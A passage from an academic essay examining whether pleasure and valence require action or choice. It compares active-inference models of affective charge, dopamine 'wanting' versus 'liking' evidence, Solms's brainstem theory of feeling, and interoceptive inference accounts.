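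They simulated it in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a penalty in the other, and a cue elsewhere that showed which arm held the reward. The agent could check the cue first or take a shortcut straight to an arm. It had 64 trials, and the reward changed sides after the first 32. The agent began cautiously by checking the cue. As the reward kept turning up in the same place, the agent's inferred valence became positive, and it started taking the shortcut only after that. After the reversal, the shortcut led to the wrong arm. Valence turned negative and the agent went back to exploring more carefully, which Pattisapu and colleagues describe as a shift in its confidence.

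Without its upper level, this agent stops at the confidence step. It can still learn where the reward usually is, and it still has a charge on every trial. But it can't carry its confidence forward, so it begins each trial with the same default precision, regardless of how earlier trials went. Hesp and colleagues think representing valence is useful because it lets the agent adjust its confidence in advance. They present the simulation as a demonstration that the mechanism behaves sensibly, and say the next step is to fit it to people's behaviour and brain responses.

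Whether pleasure requires action depends largely on whether the feeling is the charge or the inferred state. If it is the inferred state, an agent without the upper level has no feelings, even if it has a charge. If it is the charge, pleasure needs only the confidence step, and the upper level explains mood and caution. Either way, the agent needs a set of policies with different values of G, since a single policy would always leave the charge at zero, but the policies don't have to involve a body. In *Sophisticated Affective Inference*, Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent whose affect changed as it thought through possible future events. It could ruminate until it reached unlikely but distressing outcomes, and the result resembled anxiety brought on by imagination.

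*Consciousness in active inference* argues that conscious experience depends on whether a system estimates the precision of its own action model, because incoming data mean something to a subject by affecting how far it can trust its plans. If so, a device without competing policies would feel nothing, not even pain. This is a much stronger claim than Hesp and colleagues need, and it makes the action model a condition of being conscious as well as of feeling pleasure.

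### The same charge without plans

It is possible to keep the idea of affective charge and take the policies out of it. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, did this for an agent that plays a trust game with four partners. In each round the agent invests up to 5 of its 10 units with a partner, who either cooperates, so that the agent makes a profit, or defects and keeps the investment. Charge depends on the probability p that the agent had given to the partner's actual response:

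charge = α ln(p / 0.5)

The constant α sets how strongly the agent reacts. If α is 1, a response that the agent gave a probability of 0.9 produces a charge of +0.59, and one it gave 0.2 produces −0.92. The charge doesn't depend on whether the response was good for the agent. A partner who cheats every time soon becomes predictable and produces a positive charge, while one who is generous at random does not.

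In the simulations, the agent's confidence in a partner had a strong negative correlation with how much that partner surprised it (a partial correlation of −0.66 between precision and surprise), and hardly any correlation with how much the partner paid (0.09). The agent was also slow to lose confidence in partners who had been reliable and then betrayed it. Hesp and colleagues' agent had a similar weakness, because the confidence it built up over 32 trials led it to choose the wrong arm on the next.

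Shah and Pashea's agent uses its confidence to decide how firmly to act on a prediction. But calculating that confidence requires only a prediction and an outcome, so a spectator of the game could do it just as well. In one condition, the agent tracked its confidence but couldn't use it to make choices, and the confidence varied about as much as before. In effect, their version of affective charge arises in perception rather than at the confidence step.

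Shah and Pashea state that affective precision, as they use the term, is not felt valence. This avoids the problem with Joffily and Coricelli's definition, under which a gambler could enjoy a predictable losing streak. The vocabulary can still mislead, because a system can have "affective charge" in one published sense and lack it in another.

### Better than expected

Pattisapu and colleagues also drop the comparison between policies, but they keep the preferences. Their measure of valence is utility minus expected utility. They tested it on a simulated agent that moves between connected locations to find a lost object, which it prefers to see. If the agent looks in the object's location, it sees the object with probability 0.95.

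The agent's initial beliefs strongly affect how it feels about the same discovery. Suppose its preferences give 0.9 to seeing the object and 0.1 to not seeing it. If it is certain the object is in the place it is about to check, finding it there has a valence of only +0.11, while not finding it has a valence of −2.09. If it thinks the object is equally likely to be in any of ten places, finding it at the first attempt has a valence of +1.99, while not finding it has a valence of only −0.21. This is why, in the simulations, the agent that correctly remembered where the object was stayed calm throughout. The agent that remembered wrongly became angry when it looked, then gradually less alert, and finally relaxed when it found the object elsewhere.

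In two further scenarios the object was missing. An agent that allowed for this possibility ended up calm, but one that was sure the object must be somewhere swung between anger and depression, because it couldn't conclude that the object was missing and so kept expecting to find it. The emotion labels come from combining valence with arousal, and Pattisapu and colleagues acknowledge that they checked them only against common sense, not human data. The agent's emotions are calculated from its beliefs and, unlike those of Hesp and colleagues' agent, have no effect on it.

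Pattisapu and colleagues say their approach does not directly invoke policy selection. Their formula still includes an action model, because expected utility is an average over what the agent expects to observe *given the policy it is following*. For example, an agent walking towards the kitchen expects to see what is in the kitchen. Hesp and colleagues use an action model to rank several policies, whereas this formula uses one to forecast the results of a single policy. A friend who badly wanted the search to succeed could use the same formula while sitting in a chair, by forecasting where the searcher would look next. Valence in this sense requires preferences and forecasts, and the forecasts need to include the system's own actions only if it acts.

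*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* makes the role of the current plan more explicit. A simulated driver compares how good its future looks under its current plan with how good it looked under its last five plans. The model leaves out plans that the driver considered but did not adopt, so that they cannot cause any feeling. In one scenario, an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane, and the driver's valence becomes more negative as a collision looks more likely. At 3.4 seconds the driver brakes and swerves. Its valence starts to recover about half a second later, as the driver becomes surer that it has avoided the crash.

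This exclusion is hard to reconcile with regret, which seems to be a feeling about plans one didn't try. A driver who narrowly avoids a crash may well feel worse after realising that a side road would have avoided the danger. Hesp and colleagues' formula allows for this effect, because every policy the agent considers contributes to AC. Pattisapu and colleagues' version better handles the case of the prisoner whose options have all become worse, because the first unexpectedly bad meal has low utility however the alternatives compare.

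### Predictions about oneself

Two proposals from 2025 put the self where Hesp and colleagues put the action model. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, argue that prediction errors explain why a situation is salient but not why it is good or bad *for someone*. They divide the mind's model into a world-model, which works out what is happening and how it compares with what the person expected, and a self-model, which works out what it means for the person. Their formula is

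valence = α · PE · SR + β · V

PE is the mismatch between how a person now appears to themselves and how they expected to appear. SR is the version of the self that the situation brings to mind from autobiographical memory, and V is the valence of the remembered episode. The weights α and β control how much the present and the past contribute. Someone who stumbles over a wedding speech might compare themselves with the good speaker they thought they were, and also remember an embarrassing school play.

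As it stands, the formula doesn't distinguish doing better than expected from doing worse. Jiang and Luo say that a close match may produce confidence or pride, and a mismatch guilt or shame, but they define the mismatch as a distance, which is never negative. If α and SR are positive, a bigger mismatch makes the person feel better. If one of them is negative, a nervous speaker who turns out to be brilliant should feel ashamed. The difference between better and worse is what a theory of valence is supposed to explain, and the second term doesn't supply it, because the valence of the old memory came from an earlier use of the same formula.

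Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, adapt the formula to two interacting people, each with a model of themselves and of the other. In their version, SR measures how relevant the situation is to the self, and the second term is a fraction of earlier valence that carries over. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and earlier valence was +0.6. Falling short of one's self-expectation by 0.5 then gives a valence of −0.1 if the relevance is 0.8, but +0.25 if it is 0.1. This fits the common experience of shrugging off a failure at something one doesn't care about. However, the calculation works only if PE can be negative, and elsewhere Hinrichs and colleagues write PE as an absolute value.

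In their model, valence then biases the choice of policy. People tend to continue an interaction that is going well and to repair or leave one that is not. This reverses part of Hesp and colleagues' account, in which valence is inferred from how well policies are working before it influences them. The model does connect valence to outcomes under the current policy, but its basic formula could apply to someone who is not choosing between policies.

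How closely a self-model is tied to action depends on what it predicts. *Feeling our place in the world*, an earlier active-inference account of self-esteem, defines a self-prediction as a prediction of what one will do in a particular situation, and associates accurate self-predictions with positive valence. That makes the self-model a kind of action model. It also suggests that a person who expects to freeze in an interview, and does, should feel good about having predicted it. The account ties accuracy to being able to act appropriately, which is meant to rule this out. Jiang and Luo's self-model is mostly a store of memories, beliefs and values, so it could lead a person to feel ashamed of something that happened twenty years ago, even if they can no longer do anything about it.

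### Wanting and liking

Part of the case for Hesp and colleagues' theory is biological. Researchers in active inference have long linked the precision of policies to dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. *Born to act* cites modelling and experimental evidence that brief bursts of dopamine encode changes in this precision, and suggests reading them as affective charge. If so, raising or lowering dopamine should change how good people feel.

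Much of the evidence suggests that dopamine mainly changes what animals pursue. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward, from "liking", its pleasantness when it arrives. It describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's main reward regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their signs of enjoyment.

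Lip-licking might occur without any feeling, so the human evidence matters. Robinson and Berridge report that people with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Dopamine-receptor blockers lower people's ratings of how much they want more food or drugs, but not their ratings of how much they like them, according to the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Raising dopamine doesn't reliably produce pleasure. In *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012) gave healthy volunteers one of two doses of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, or none. Neither dose changed their positive mood.

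The mood finding is a bigger problem for Hesp and colleagues than the milkshake finding. They could answer the milkshake finding by saying that a drink's sweetness is a sensory pleasure, while their theory concerns how things are going overall. That answer doesn't work for mood, which is exactly what inferred valence resembles.

They have a better reply if they distinguish charge from valence. If dopamine carries the charge, it is one piece of evidence for valence, which the upper level can combine with its existing beliefs and other evidence. A moderate rise in dopamine need not change the conclusion, just as one setback didn't in the earlier example. L-DOPA also raises dopamine for hours, whereas charge is a brief update when a plan turns out better or worse than the agent believed. Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, found an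 effect closer to what one would expect from the theory. People who imagined pleasant future events under L-DOPA later predicted that those events would give them more pleasure. Dopamine seems to have affected their assessment of possible futures, which is what an action model provides.

This reply saves the theory, but the theory then makes no predictions about pleasure until someone specifies what other evidence can outweigh affective charge. One could also give up the connection with dopamine and keep the mathematics. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, a 2024 paper that builds on affective charge, already concedes that it is unclear what neural mechanisms could implement it. But without the connection to dopamine, the rats are harder to dismiss. They had stopped pursuing anything, so if their reactions to sugar were a sign of pleasure, that pleasure depended very little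 on confidence in a plan for getting sugar.

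## Do feelings arise in the brainstem to settle choices between needs?

If the rats that no longer pursued food could still enjoy sugar, pleasure may come from something more basic than confidence in a plan. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks it comes from how the body regulates its needs. In his theory, feelings arise in the upper brainstem, the top of the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. They guide an animal's choices when several needs compete and it has no ready-made response. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) put the theory in mathematical form. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) set out the argument at greater length, and Solms's book *The Hidden Spring* (2021) brought it to more readers. Solms and Friston offer it as a theory of all consciousness, because they take feeling to be the basic form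 of consciousness.

### From a thermostat to a feeling

Homeostasis keeps a variable such as body temperature close to a preferred value, which Solms and Friston call its settling point. For human core temperature, they give a range of 36.5 to 37.5 degrees. On their account, moving away from the settling point is unpleasant, moving back towards it is pleasant, and the feeling stops on arrival. A swimmer whose temperature is climbing back from 35 to 36 degrees would feel pleasure, while someone at a steady 37 would feel nothing about their temperature.

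In Solms's theory, as in Joffily and Coricelli's, pleasure depends on a change rather than a level. Balduzzi complained that rate theories leave the reference point to the modeller, but in Solms's theory the biology of the species fixes it. Active inference treats settling points as prior beliefs, and Solms holds that experience cannot override the ones that concern vital needs. The cold therefore still counts as an error for a climber stranded overnight, even if she fully expects it. Solms calls this rising "uncertainty", but he uses the word in a technical sense, since the climber may have no doubt about what is coming.

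On this theory, homeostasis alone does not produce feelings. Solms denies that thermostats are conscious, and notes that the human body regulates blood pressure without the person feeling anything. *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) explains that a thermostat would have no use for feelings because it controls a single quantity. An error of 8 out of 10 in that quantity is always worse than an error of 5, so a fixed rule can deal with every case.

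An animal's needs cannot be added into a single total. In Solms's example, fear of 5 out of 10 and sleepiness of 9 out of 10 do not make a total need of 14 out of 20 that the animal could reduce just by sleeping. Giving each need a fixed weight would not work either, because fear matters more than sleepiness in some situations and less in others. Solms concludes that the brain must treat needs as separate categories, and suggests that this is why thirst feels different from fear. The animal must also rank its needs, because it cannot eat and sleep at the same time.

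Solms counts emotional needs as homeostatic too. Fleeing corrects a danger signal, and crying for a lost parent corrects a separation signal. He also follows the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp in recognising a drive to explore, which takes over when no other need is pressing and gives people a sense of interest in the world. The pleasure of a crossword presumably comes from this drive, though its settling point is harder to identify than the one for temperature.

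According to Solms, the brain ranks needs mainly in the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a midbrain region at the top of the brainstem where error signals from all the needs converge. The PAG ranks them in light of the opportunities around the animal, which the neighbouring superior colliculi represent as a simple map. Solms takes this arrangement from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, whose paper *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) argues that an upper brainstem system brings together what an animal needs, where things are and what it could do. On Solms's account, the animal feels only the top-ranked need and deals with the others automatically. For example, someone escaping from danger might wet themselves without thinking about it.

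Solms accepts that evolution could in principle have supplied rules for ranking needs in every predictable situation, however unwieldy those rules became. But no rule covers a situation that neither the animal nor its ancestors have met. He imagines someone trying to escape from a burning building through a room full of carbon dioxide. Breathing is normally automatic, but breathing faster will not help here. The person does not know the way out and has to find it by moving. The feeling of suffocation eases if they move towards better air and grows if they don't.

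Merker uses a similar case, and thinks that breathing enters consciousness when the person has to do something about it. The contrast between breathing and blood pressure is the most persuasive part of the argument. Both are vital, and the body usually regulates both automatically. But people can often get more air by choosing what to do next, whereas they seldom have a comparable choice about their blood pressure. Breathing is also the one that produces a powerful feeling when automatic regulation fails.

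On Solms's account, a feeling should fade once the response to a need becomes reliable. He thinks that learning turns solutions that people reached through feeling into automatic habits, which leaves consciousness with the problems they have not yet solved. This fits learning to drive better than it fits the pleasures of routine. Many people enjoy the same breakfast every day, although eating it poses no unsolved problem. Solms could answer that the breakfast is pleasant because it reduces their hunger. But it does so predictably, and on his account a predictable response to a need does not have to involve feeling.

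### Three ways to lower free energy

Solms and Friston express the theory in a few quantities. M is the system's action, and φ(M) is the sensation that results. Q is the system's belief about hidden causes, and ψ(Q) is the sensation it predicts from that belief. The prediction error is e = φ(M) − ψ(Q), and ω is its precision. Free energy is then

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

and the system can lower it in three ways:

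Action: dM/dt = −ωe · ∂φ/∂M

Perception: dQ/dt = ωe · ∂ψ/∂Q

Precision: dω/dt = ½(1/ω − e²)

(Solms's 2019 paper prints the first two with the opposite signs, which would fit an error defined as prediction minus sensation. The precision equation is the same either way.)

Suppose a person's temperature is 35 degrees and their body predicts 37, so e is −2. If shivering produces warmth, the person shivers more under the action equation. Under the perception equation, the prediction falls towards 35. Since Solms holds that experience cannot revise the body's predictions about vital needs, action has to correct most of the error. Precision, ω, multiplies the error in both equations, so it affects action as well as belief.

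The precision equation adjusts ω until it equals 1 divided by the squared error. An error of 0.5 gives a resting precision of 4, and an error of 2 gives 0.25. If ω starts at 1, it initially rises at a rate of 0.375 in the first case and falls at a rate of 1.5 in the second. With no error, ω would grow without limit. Solms says no real organism can reach this state of perfect rest.

Solms and Friston identify this adjustment of precision with consciousness. Precision rises when things promise to turn out as expected, which feels good, and falls when uncertainty takes over, which feels bad. This can give the opposite verdict from Joffily and Coricelli's theory. If the error stays at 2 while ω falls from 1 to 0.25, F falls from 2 to 1.19, which Joffily and Coricelli would count as pleasant. But Solms and Friston measure uncertainty by the average F that the system can expect at a given precision.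 Apart from a constant, this is −½ ln ω, which rises from 0 to 0.69. For them, the same adjustment is unpleasant. (They call this average "expected free energy", but it is simpler than G, because it does not compare policies.)

The system in this example does not have to act. The error depends on M, but M can stay fixed while ω changes. A device with a thermometer and no heater could adjust its precision to how erratic the readings were, and by the equation its precision would rise whenever they became steadier. The equation contains one error and one precision, so it does not require competing needs either. A thermostat could run all three equations if it learned how reliable its thermometer was.

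Only the verbal argument rules out feeling in such a thermostat, which has no conflicting needs and makes no difficult choices. Solms and Friston point out that a machine can have preset precisions, as large parts of the human nervous system do, and then its responses are automatic. That explains why an ordinary thermostat feels nothing, but it doesn't apply to one that calibrates itself. Solms cannot treat the mathematics as a loose illustration of the verbal argument, because he told a commentator who called his models metaphors that concepts such as entropy are "anything but metaphors".

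One way to reconcile the two is to separate the purpose of feelings from what they consist of. Perhaps they evolved to guide choices but consist of precision control, so a person could have a feeling with no choice to make. This would explain how a patient who is awake but paralysed during surgery can suffer, but it would also mean that the thermometer without a heater has feelings. Alternatively, feeling might consist of ranking needs in order to act. The thermometer would then have no feelings, but the equations would be only part of the theory. Solms gives some support to both readings. He describes the adjustment of ω as affect in its own right, but he also says that the organism feels values "for purposes of choice".

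Solms does require a more basic kind of action. A system that resists breaking down must be able to counteract the forces that would destroy it, and he counts autonomic reflexes such as sweating as a way of doing so. The thermometer has no way to do this. But Solms presents this ability as a condition for being a self-organising system, and on his theory many systems that meet it have no feelings.

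Using a single precision also creates a problem within the theory. Once ω settles, an error pushes action with a strength of ωe, which equals 1/e. An error of 2 then gives a push of 0.5, while an error of 0.5 gives a push of 2, so a person in more danger would respond less. The verbal account implies the reverse, because a large deviation is supposed to arouse the brain and draw attention. Solms partly resolves this by writing that losing confidence in a prediction means gaining confidence in the errors that contradict it. In the burning building, confidence in the current direction would fall as confidence in the suffocation signal rose, which requires at least two precisions. Solms and Friston do say that every sensation has its own precision, but a fuller model would have to specify which of them determines whether the person feels good or bad.

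### Coma, stimulation and drugs

Solms's case for the brainstem starts with coma. In the late 1940s, Moruzzi and Magoun found that stimulating certain cell groups in an animal's brainstem activated its whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and that lesions in the same places could leave the animal comatose. According to a 2016 study that Solms cites, damage to two cubic millimetres of the human brainstem is enough to abolish consciousness. Solms and Friston locate the smallest such lesion in the PAG, but Solms's 2019 paper puts it in or near the parabrachial nuclei, which are in the pons, below the midbrain. The location matters because Solms thinks the PAG ranks the needs. A lesion in the pons would show that consciousness depends on the brain's arousal system, but would be much weaker evidence that it depends on ranking needs.

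Critics object that the brainstem may enable feeling without producing it, just as a power cable keeps a computer running without doing any of the computing. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the brainstem nuclei "enablers" that do not provide the content of consciousness. Merker sketches four ways in which the cortex and the brainstem might divide the work, ranging from consciousness that depends on connections within the cortex to consciousness in the brainstem alone. In all four, the waking cortex needs activation from the brainstem, so coma cannot show which is right. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, their review of Solms's book. Both sides agree that the brainstem is necessary for consciousness but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

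Solms replies that the brainstem affects the quality of feelings as well as the level of wakefulness. He and Friston write that electrical stimulation of the PAG produces the most intense feelings known in humans, citing reviews by Panksepp and Merker. The *Précis* gives a less direct example, a report on one patient who suddenly became severely depressed when surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, a different part of the midbrain. Solms also points out that the main drugs for depression and psychosis act on chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which come from cells in the upper brainstem. In a brain-imaging study by Damasio and colleagues, people experiencing intense fear, sadness, anger or joy showed the most activation in the upper brainstem, while activity in the cortex decreased.

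If the brainstem only kept the cortex switched on, it would not have such specific effects. But the people in these studies also had a cortex that receives signals from the brainstem, so their feelings may have depended on how the cortex responded. The drugs' effects are especially hard to interpret because the chemicals they affect act throughout the brain.

Damage to the cortex is more informative. Patients who have lost the insula on both sides of the brain still report feelings, although some theorists locate feeling in this region of the cortex. Solms adds that these patients are more emotional than before. This is good evidence that feeling does not arise only in the insula, but it could still arise elsewhere in the cortex. Damasio, whose study of these patients Solms cites, includes the insula among several structures that contribute to feelings, and thinks that consciousness also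 requires imagery from the cortex.

Solms argues that the evidence as a whole meets the standard of a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to show that two functions are separate. A double dissociation requires that damage to one place impair the first function and spare the second, while damage to another place does the reverse. The facts Solms lists support a dissociation in only one direction. Brainstem lesions abolish both feeling and thought, whereas loss of the cortex, on his interpretation, abolishes thought and spares feeling. If that interpretation is right, the evidence is enough to show that feeling does not require the cortex.

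### Animals and children without a cortex

Merker reports that rats whose whole cortex has been removed can, once they recover, climb, groom, play, swim, eat and defend themselves. They do as well as normal rats on a number of learning tests, and a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups to maturity, though they show some deficiencies as mothers. Cats that lost their cortex in infancy can solve a visual task in a T-shaped maze.

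These animals do more than react reflexively, and their play is hard to describe without mentioning enjoyment. But Merker notes that some of their behaviour depends on the basal ganglia and the basal forebrain, which lie above the brainstem and remain after the operation. So if the rats do feel pleasure, the cortex isn't necessary for it, but the brainstem alone may not be sufficient.

More evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper, who treated severe epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic. They summarised 750 of these operations in 1954 and were struck that patients never lost consciousness, even while the tissue was being removed. But each patient still had plenty of cortex left. Adults who suffer massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically enter a vegetative state, in which they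 are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts brainstem mechanisms that normally receive input from the cortex. If so, these adults cannot show how a healthy brainstem would function alone.

The most discussed evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which most of the cortex is missing from before birth. In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999) assessed four children who lacked a cortex and found them all conscious by the ordinary criteria of a neurological examination. Merker, quoted by Solms, describes reading more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers of children with hydranencephaly, then spending a week at DisneyWorld with five of the families, whose affected children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed, and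 cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. They preferred particular toys and tunes, and familiar adults could build up games with them from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on favourite toys.

Merker gives particular weight to the children's absence seizures, brief episodes in which a person stares blankly and stops responding. The parents recognised these episodes and could tell when their child was "back". This suggests that the children were conscious between seizures, although a seizure could also interrupt responsiveness in someone with no experience at all.

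Ing and colleagues doubt that the children's brains provide a clean test. Hydranencephaly probably results from a blockage of both carotid arteries early in pregnancy. The back of the brain begins to get its blood from other arteries at around that time, which would explain why most case reports describe some surviving cortex there. A scan of one 16-year-old patient showed glucose uptake at the back and front of the brain, which suggests that the remaining cortex was working. The brain can also reorganise itself far more before birth than in adulthood. Ing and colleagues conclude that the surviving cortex may be enough to support consciousness in these children. Their evidence that it functions comes from a single scan, so this is only a possibility, but describing the children as "born without a cortex" still overstates the case for the brainstem.

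A further objection is that behaviour does not establish experience, even in a child with no cortex. Schiff (2005) describes patients in a persistent vegetative state who occasionally produce fragments of behaviour, apparently from isolated brain networks that have survived. The children with hydranencephaly do much more, reacting in ways that fit the situation and change as a game develops. Still, a sceptic could regard a laugh as a more elaborate response of the same kind.

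Solms replies that nobody can be certain that anyone else is conscious, so requiring certainty would rule out attributing consciousness to any other person. He adds that people describe what they feel when surgeons stimulate their brainstems, and that this is as good as evidence about other minds can get. His reply works against general scepticism about other minds. It is less effective against the specific doubt that feelings can arise without a cortex, because the patients who can describe their feelings have a cortex, and the children who lack most of theirs cannot speak.

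Solms also suggests using voluntary action as an objective marker of sentience. This is reasonable for animals, but the marker could not test whether feeling requires choice. It would detect feeling only in systems that choose, so the results would always appear to support the theory, even if systems that don't choose also had feelings.

### Why would ranking needs feel like anything?

Even if the brainstem does everything Solms thinks it does, that doesn't seem to explain why the animal feels anything. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with experience the hard problem of consciousness. A robot might rank its needs, adjust its precisions and find its way out of the burning building without feeling any alarm.

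Solms's main reply is that researchers should try to explain feeling rather than vision, their usual example. People can perceive things without being aware of them, so the function of vision unsurprisingly fails to explain experience, whereas an unfelt feeling seems to be a contradiction. A referee of the 2018 paper objected that the theory explains consciousness by its function, and so faces the hard problem like any other functional theory. Solms and Friston answered that experience is harder to separate from the function of feeling than from the function of vision.

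This argument has a gap. Feelings are felt by definition, but nothing in the meaning of "precision control" implies that it is a feeling. Solms's argument from competing needs has a similar gap. He argues that needs must differ in quality because they cannot share a single scale, and that this is at least one reason for qualia, the felt qualities of experience. But a database can keep hunger and fatigue in separate columns without feeling either. The argument shows that a brain must represent needs as different in kind, but not why any of them should feel like something.

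Solms and Friston concede that an unfelt signal could in principle have done the same job. They compare feelings with legs. Many animals move without legs, but that is no reason to doubt that others walk on them. This is a fair answer to the objection that the theory fails merely because an unfeeling equivalent is conceivable. The comparison is less helpful as an explanation, because we can explain step by step how legs move a body forward, but not how a change in precision becomes a pleasure.

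Solms would reject the demand for an account of how brains produce feelings, because he does not think they do. He compares brain activity and feeling to lightning and thunder, which he says do not cause each other but both come from an electrical discharge. In the same way, one process looks like brain activity from outside and is a feeling for the creature it occurs in. But Solms and Friston allow that even a computer could have a subjective perspective in the minimal sense of being something, so they still need to explain why some systems have feelings from their own perspective and others do not. Solms regards building a conscious machine as the ultimate test of an answer, and his team has since built an artificial agent on these principles. However, people who doubt that precision control is enough for feeling will have the same doubt about the agent.

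Solms and Friston claim to have identified conditions that are sufficient for feeling. Even if they are right, pleasure might not require choice, because some other process might also be sufficient. To rule out pleasure in a system that never chooses, they would have to show that their conditions are necessary, and their comparison with legs suggests that they do not believe this.

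## Must the signals behind valence come from the body?

Solms ties feeling to hard choices between bodily needs. Other researchers also tie feeling to the body but don't require hard choices. They hold that people have feelings because the brain constantly predicts the body's internal condition in order to regulate it. This idea is usually called interoceptive inference, after interoception, the sensing of that internal condition. If they are right, feeling depends on action, although the action may be only a change in heart rate.

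### Predictions that regulate the body

*Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) extends active inference's account of movement to internal organs. The brain's prediction about an internal signal works as a set-point, and autonomic reflexes remove the difference between the set-point and the actual signal. On this account, when someone blushes with embarrassment, the brain has predicted the internal sensations of blushing, and the blood vessels widen to produce them. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* (Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston, 2017) gives the example of a heart that changes how hard and how fast it beats to cancel a prediction error about blood pressure, and counts this as action, just like moving an arm.

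Regulating the body doesn't always take a plan. Seth and Friston describe two responses to low blood sugar. If the brain gives the error high precision, reflexes release stored glucose. If it lowers that precision, the person can cook and eat a meal instead. *Emotion and allostatic control* (Caria and Pezzulo, 2026) similarly divides emotion regulation into implicit and explicit kinds. Implicit regulation lowers F, as when a person's heart speeds up in danger. Explicit regulation compares policies by their G, as when a sad person decides to smile in company. A creature capable only of implicit regulation would constantly act on its own body without having an action model.

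Seth and Friston propose that the content of an emotion is the brain's belief about what is causing the body's signals, and that any representation that generates predictions about the body has affective content. In 2016 they acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for or against such predictions, and based their case on anatomy and an analogy with vision. The areas of cortex that control internal organs lack a well-formed version of the layer that would receive error signals from below, so they seem better suited to sending predictions than to receiving error signals. This is evidence about how the brain regulates the body, but it doesn't show whether that regulation is what people feel.

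### Does bodily content make a feeling good or bad?

Fernández Velasco and Loev objected in 2020 that interoceptive predictions cannot be what makes an experience affective. People can feel their heart beating or their stomach working without feeling good or bad. Patients with pain asymbolia recognise pain as a sensation but are indifferent to it. Patients with Cotard syndrome, who believe that they are dead, seem to lose their feelings in general while still sensing their bodies normally.

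A narrower version of the theory avoids some of these cases. Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, emphasise "instrumental interoceptive inference", in which the brain makes predictions to control the body rather than just to learn about it. Noticing one's pulse would then lack valence because it doesn't regulate anything.

Fernández Velasco and Loev reply that this still doesn't explain why some feelings are good and others bad. If a pleasant feeling is a prediction that temperature, blood sugar and so on will stay within safe limits, an unpleasant feeling should be a prediction that they will leave those limits. But predictions of this kind work by bringing about what they predict, so a frightened animal would push its own body into danger. Fernández Velasco and Loev accept that something like this might happen in depression, but it is a poor account of ordinary fear. The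 predicted bodily changes don't determine whether a feeling is good or bad either, because a heart can race at the sight of a bear or of a lover.

They also object that many pleasures have no obvious connection with regulating the body. The body has no set-point for cello music, and it is hard to think of an internal variable that a good joke corrects. A defender could say that music affects the body indirectly or later, but the pleasure of music can be intense, and there is little reason to think its bodily benefits are equally large.

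Ondobaka and colleagues offer a possible explanation of what makes a feeling good or bad. They link valence to changes in interoceptive prediction error, so that a fall in the error is pleasant and a rise is unpleasant. Solms's stranded climber fits this proposal, because her brain keeps predicting a safe temperature while the growing error makes the cold unpleasant. However, Seth and Friston say a key prediction of their framework is that emotional content depends mainly on interoceptive predictions rather than on errors. A theory in which errors determine whether a feeling is good or bad conflicts with part of that claim.

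### Expected progress from any source

Fernández Velasco and Loev keep the predictive-processing claim that people experience only predictions, and they use it to revise the rate theory too. People experience valence, they argue, so it must be a prediction, and the rate at which error is falling is not one. They conclude that felt valence is the *expected* rate, the view they later applied to the feeling of knowing. The actual rate might be a kind of unconscious valence.

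On their account, the brain also infers what is changing the expected rate. When a walker meets a bear, the bear becomes the object of the fear. The danger the walker perceives is a model of how the bear will affect future errors and what to do about it. If the brain cannot identify a cause, the result is a mood. Their theory also explains music more naturally. A listener who has lost the pattern may expect to do badly over the next few notes but well over the piece as a whole, which would explain why tension in music can be enjoyable.

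The body is one of many sources of such errors, so this theory doesn't require valence to come from bodily signals. Like Van de Cruys's version of the rate theory, it doesn't require action either, although in creatures that have policies, feelings make some policies more likely than others.

The argument depends on the premise that people never experience errors or changes in them. Predictive-processing theorists generally accept this, but someone who finds the rate theory convincing could reasonably reject the premise instead. Some cases are also hard for the rate theory to explain. A runner with a cramp who knows that it will pass within a minute expects the error to fall quickly, but the cramp still hurts. Fernández Velasco and Loev allow for expectations over different timescales, so they could say that the runner expects the next few seconds to be bad even if the next minute looks good.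 But they would then have to explain why the shorter timescale dominates for the runner and the longer one for the listener.

### Regulation during dreamless sleep

The narrower version of interoceptive inference has another problem, because the nervous system continues to regulate the body in anticipation of its needs (allostasis) during dreamless sleep. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) therefore separates unconscious from conscious regulation. It proposes that conscious regulation may also require the system both to adjust the precision of interoceptive errors from moment to moment to suit its situation, and to have a model of itself that covers the future and what would happen if things were different.

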